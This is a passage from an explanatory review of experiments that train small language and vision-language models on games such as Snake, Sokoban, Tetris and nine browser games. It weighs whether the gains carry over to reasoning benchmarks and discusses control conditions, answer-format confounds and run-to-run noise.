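The results on seven unfamiliar Atari games are more mixed. The model's score rose in five of them, stayed at −26 in Pong and fell from 9 to 0 in Breakout. The paper highlights that the total nearly doubled, from 1,253 to 2,251, but 70% of that increase comes from *Ms. Pac-Man*, where points are more plentiful. V-MAGE adopted Elo ratings to avoid adding raw points across games.

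The study's controls are its strongest part. Each row below is a version of the model with different Snake training. The score is an average over three groups of benchmarks: mathematics with pictures, geometry, and arithmetic about scenes of simple 3D objects.

| Training on Snake | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1 |
| Reinforcement learning with correct moves | 62.3 |
| The same, with the board given only as text | 59.6 |
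| The same, with random moves marked as correct | 49.4 |
| Imitation of the same data | 47.2 |

In the random-move control, the model practiced the same answer format but gained almost nothing, so the gains from training required correct feedback about the game, not just practice with the format. The control doesn't rule out general reasoning practice as the source of those gains, because random feedback doesn't reward careful reasoning of any kind.

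Several other results suggest that general reasoning practice explains much of the gain. Scores rose by 13.2 points on average, but by 27.7 on the object scenes and only 1.7 on the mathematics benchmarks. MM-Eureka, a model of the same size trained on mathematics questions, also did well on the object scenes, scoring 79.3 against 82.6 for the Snake model. The Snake training had no mathematics questions, but its prompts included advice to work out distances between coordinates, so it did involve some mathematics. Leaving out such advice lowered the average from 62.3 to 59.5.

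One of the paper's main comparisons probably reflects answer format. Xie, Ma and colleagues report that their model, after training on both games, beat MM-Eureka by 28.7 points on geometry. MM-Eureka scored 53.1% on one of the two geometry sets and 3.8% on the other, where the untrained model scored 45.6%. Mathematics training is unlikely to have lowered its score that much on only one set. More likely, the grading software couldn't read its answers.

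The training doesn't seem to have improved the model's visual perception. Its average score on general perception benchmarks went from 72.4 to 72.2, and training on text-only boards produced about four fifths of the gain on the reasoning benchmarks. Tong and colleagues report better perception after GameQA training, based on a manual review of a small sample of answers. But they kept the image encoder fixed, so any improvement must come from how the rest of the model uses the same visual information.

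### Practice through play

In *Lmgame Bench*, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a text-only model, in a closed loop. It played either Sokoban on a six-by-six board or a tiny version of Tetris with two kinds of block, and learned from the results of whole sequences of moves. The control was the same model without this training.

| Test | Untrained | Trained on Sokoban | Trained on Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
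| Sokoban, 6×6 | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
| Sokoban, 8×8 | 5.9 | 9.0 | 6.7 |
| Tetris, one kind of block | 9.0 | 17.6 | 49.5 |
| Tetris, two kinds of block | 4.7 | 5.1 | 14.5 |
| Blocksworld, text | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
| Blocksworld, 1D | 17.9 | 32.7 | 21.5 |
| Blocksworld, 2D | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| WebShop | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |
| GSM8K, one attempt | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| BIRD | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |

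Blocksworld is a puzzle about stacking blocks in a required order, and WebShop is a simulated online store. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics questions, and BIRD is a set of questions on database queries.

Practice at Sokoban improved the model's results on Tetris, and improved them a great deal on two versions of Blocksworld. Its results didn't improve on the third version, which presents the same puzzle in ordinary text. Better planning should have helped there too, so the model may instead have become better at reading positions laid out as a grid, which Sokoban, Tetris and the other two versions of Blocksworld all use.

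Format is also a bigger concern here than in the Snake study, because the tests used the same style of prompt as training and the experiment had no control with random rewards. A model that had learned to reply with valid actions over many turns would probably do better in WebShop even if it had learned nothing about planning.

Training by playing games didn't improve scores on the fixed question sets. GSM8K scores, which had little room to improve, stayed about the same, and BIRD scores fell by 5 to 7.5 points. Neither set is about games, so the result doesn't show whether playing Sokoban would help a model answer questions about Sokoban. GameQA's generator would make that missing test easy to run.

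*Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025) reports transfer between two small grid games. An agent trained on Minesweeper improved over repeated attempts at FrozenLake, where the player crosses ice without falling into holes, and an agent trained on FrozenLake improved at Minesweeper. The model's weights stayed fixed during the second game. The rising scores show that the agents could learn a new game, but they are weak evidence that the earlier training helped, because an untrained model might also improve with repeated attempts.

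### A program that judges every move

Live play usually gives a model feedback only at the end, when it is hard to tell which of several hundred moves caused a loss. *APPRENTICE* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a rule-based expert program for each of nine browser games. The program reads the game's variables and can supply a good action at any moment, which gives live play something like GameQA's annotated reasoning steps. The tested model receives screenshots and a record of its last step and the keys it is holding, but not the game's variables. It controls the keyboard and mouse, and the game pauses every 50 milliseconds.

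The team trained Qwen3.5-4B in two stages. The model first imitated 1,125 successful games by the expert programs, then played on its own while an expert program judged each action. The tests covered 45 tasks, with eight attempts at each from new random starting points.

| Model | Tasks completed | Average progress |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, untrained | 4.7% | 26.2% |
| After imitation | 43.3% | 67.8% |
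| After imitation and judged practice | 57.8% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, untrained on these games | 18.1% | 42.7% |

Some moves matter more than others, so the training gives them different weights. For each moment, a simulation counts how many wrong actions in a row the expert could still recover from. If that number is $\sigma_t$, the weight of the moment is

$$\kappa_t = 1 + \frac{\beta}{1 + \sigma_t}$$

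where $\beta$ sets the strength of the effect. A moment when one mistake is fatal has $\sigma_t = 0$ and gets the full weight of $1 + \beta$, while a moment that allows four mistakes gets $1 + \beta/5$. In Sokoban, the move before a box gets stuck against the wrong wall would get the full weight.

Judged practice didn't always help. The second stage combined copying the expert's action with a reward for matching it. The model's success rate was 43.3% before this stage. It fell to 28.1% with copying alone, 39.4% with the reward alone, and 40.6% with both but without the weights. The reward also gives no credit for a good action that differs from the expert's. A stored solution causes the same problem when a puzzle has two shortest routes.

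A larger model added an explanation to each of the expert's steps. Training on actions alone gave a success rate of 23.1%, and training on each action followed by its explanation gave 43.3%. The explanations helped even though the model never wrote them during play, when the software stopped each reply after the action.

Zhou and colleagues tested new random starts of the same nine games and left unfamiliar games to future work, so their results don't show whether practice in play builds an ability that carries over to other tests. Practice can also distort a live benchmark. In GameWorld's environment, a model with four billion parameters beat one with 397 billion by about 40 points after practice, but that doesn't mean the smaller model is better at games in general.

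### Small models and single training runs

Nearly all of these experiments use models with three to eight billion parameters. Tong and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL-32B, using a method that takes less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. The model gained 0.78 points on the general benchmarks and 5.01 on the held-out games, compared with 0.68 and 3.36 for the 7-billion version trained the same way. The effect therefore persists in a larger model, but the gain on general benchmarks is very small. The leading commercial models have already had extensive reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, so their general reasoning may improve even less from practice on games.

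Training also adds noise that the reported averages don't capture. Running a test five times, as Tong and colleagues did, measures how much a finished model's answers vary, but not how much the model would differ between separate training runs. Their results also fluctuated noticeably between checkpoints of the same run. The gains from Snake practice and from the expert programs are probably too large to be explained by this noise, but the half-point differences between training sets could be.
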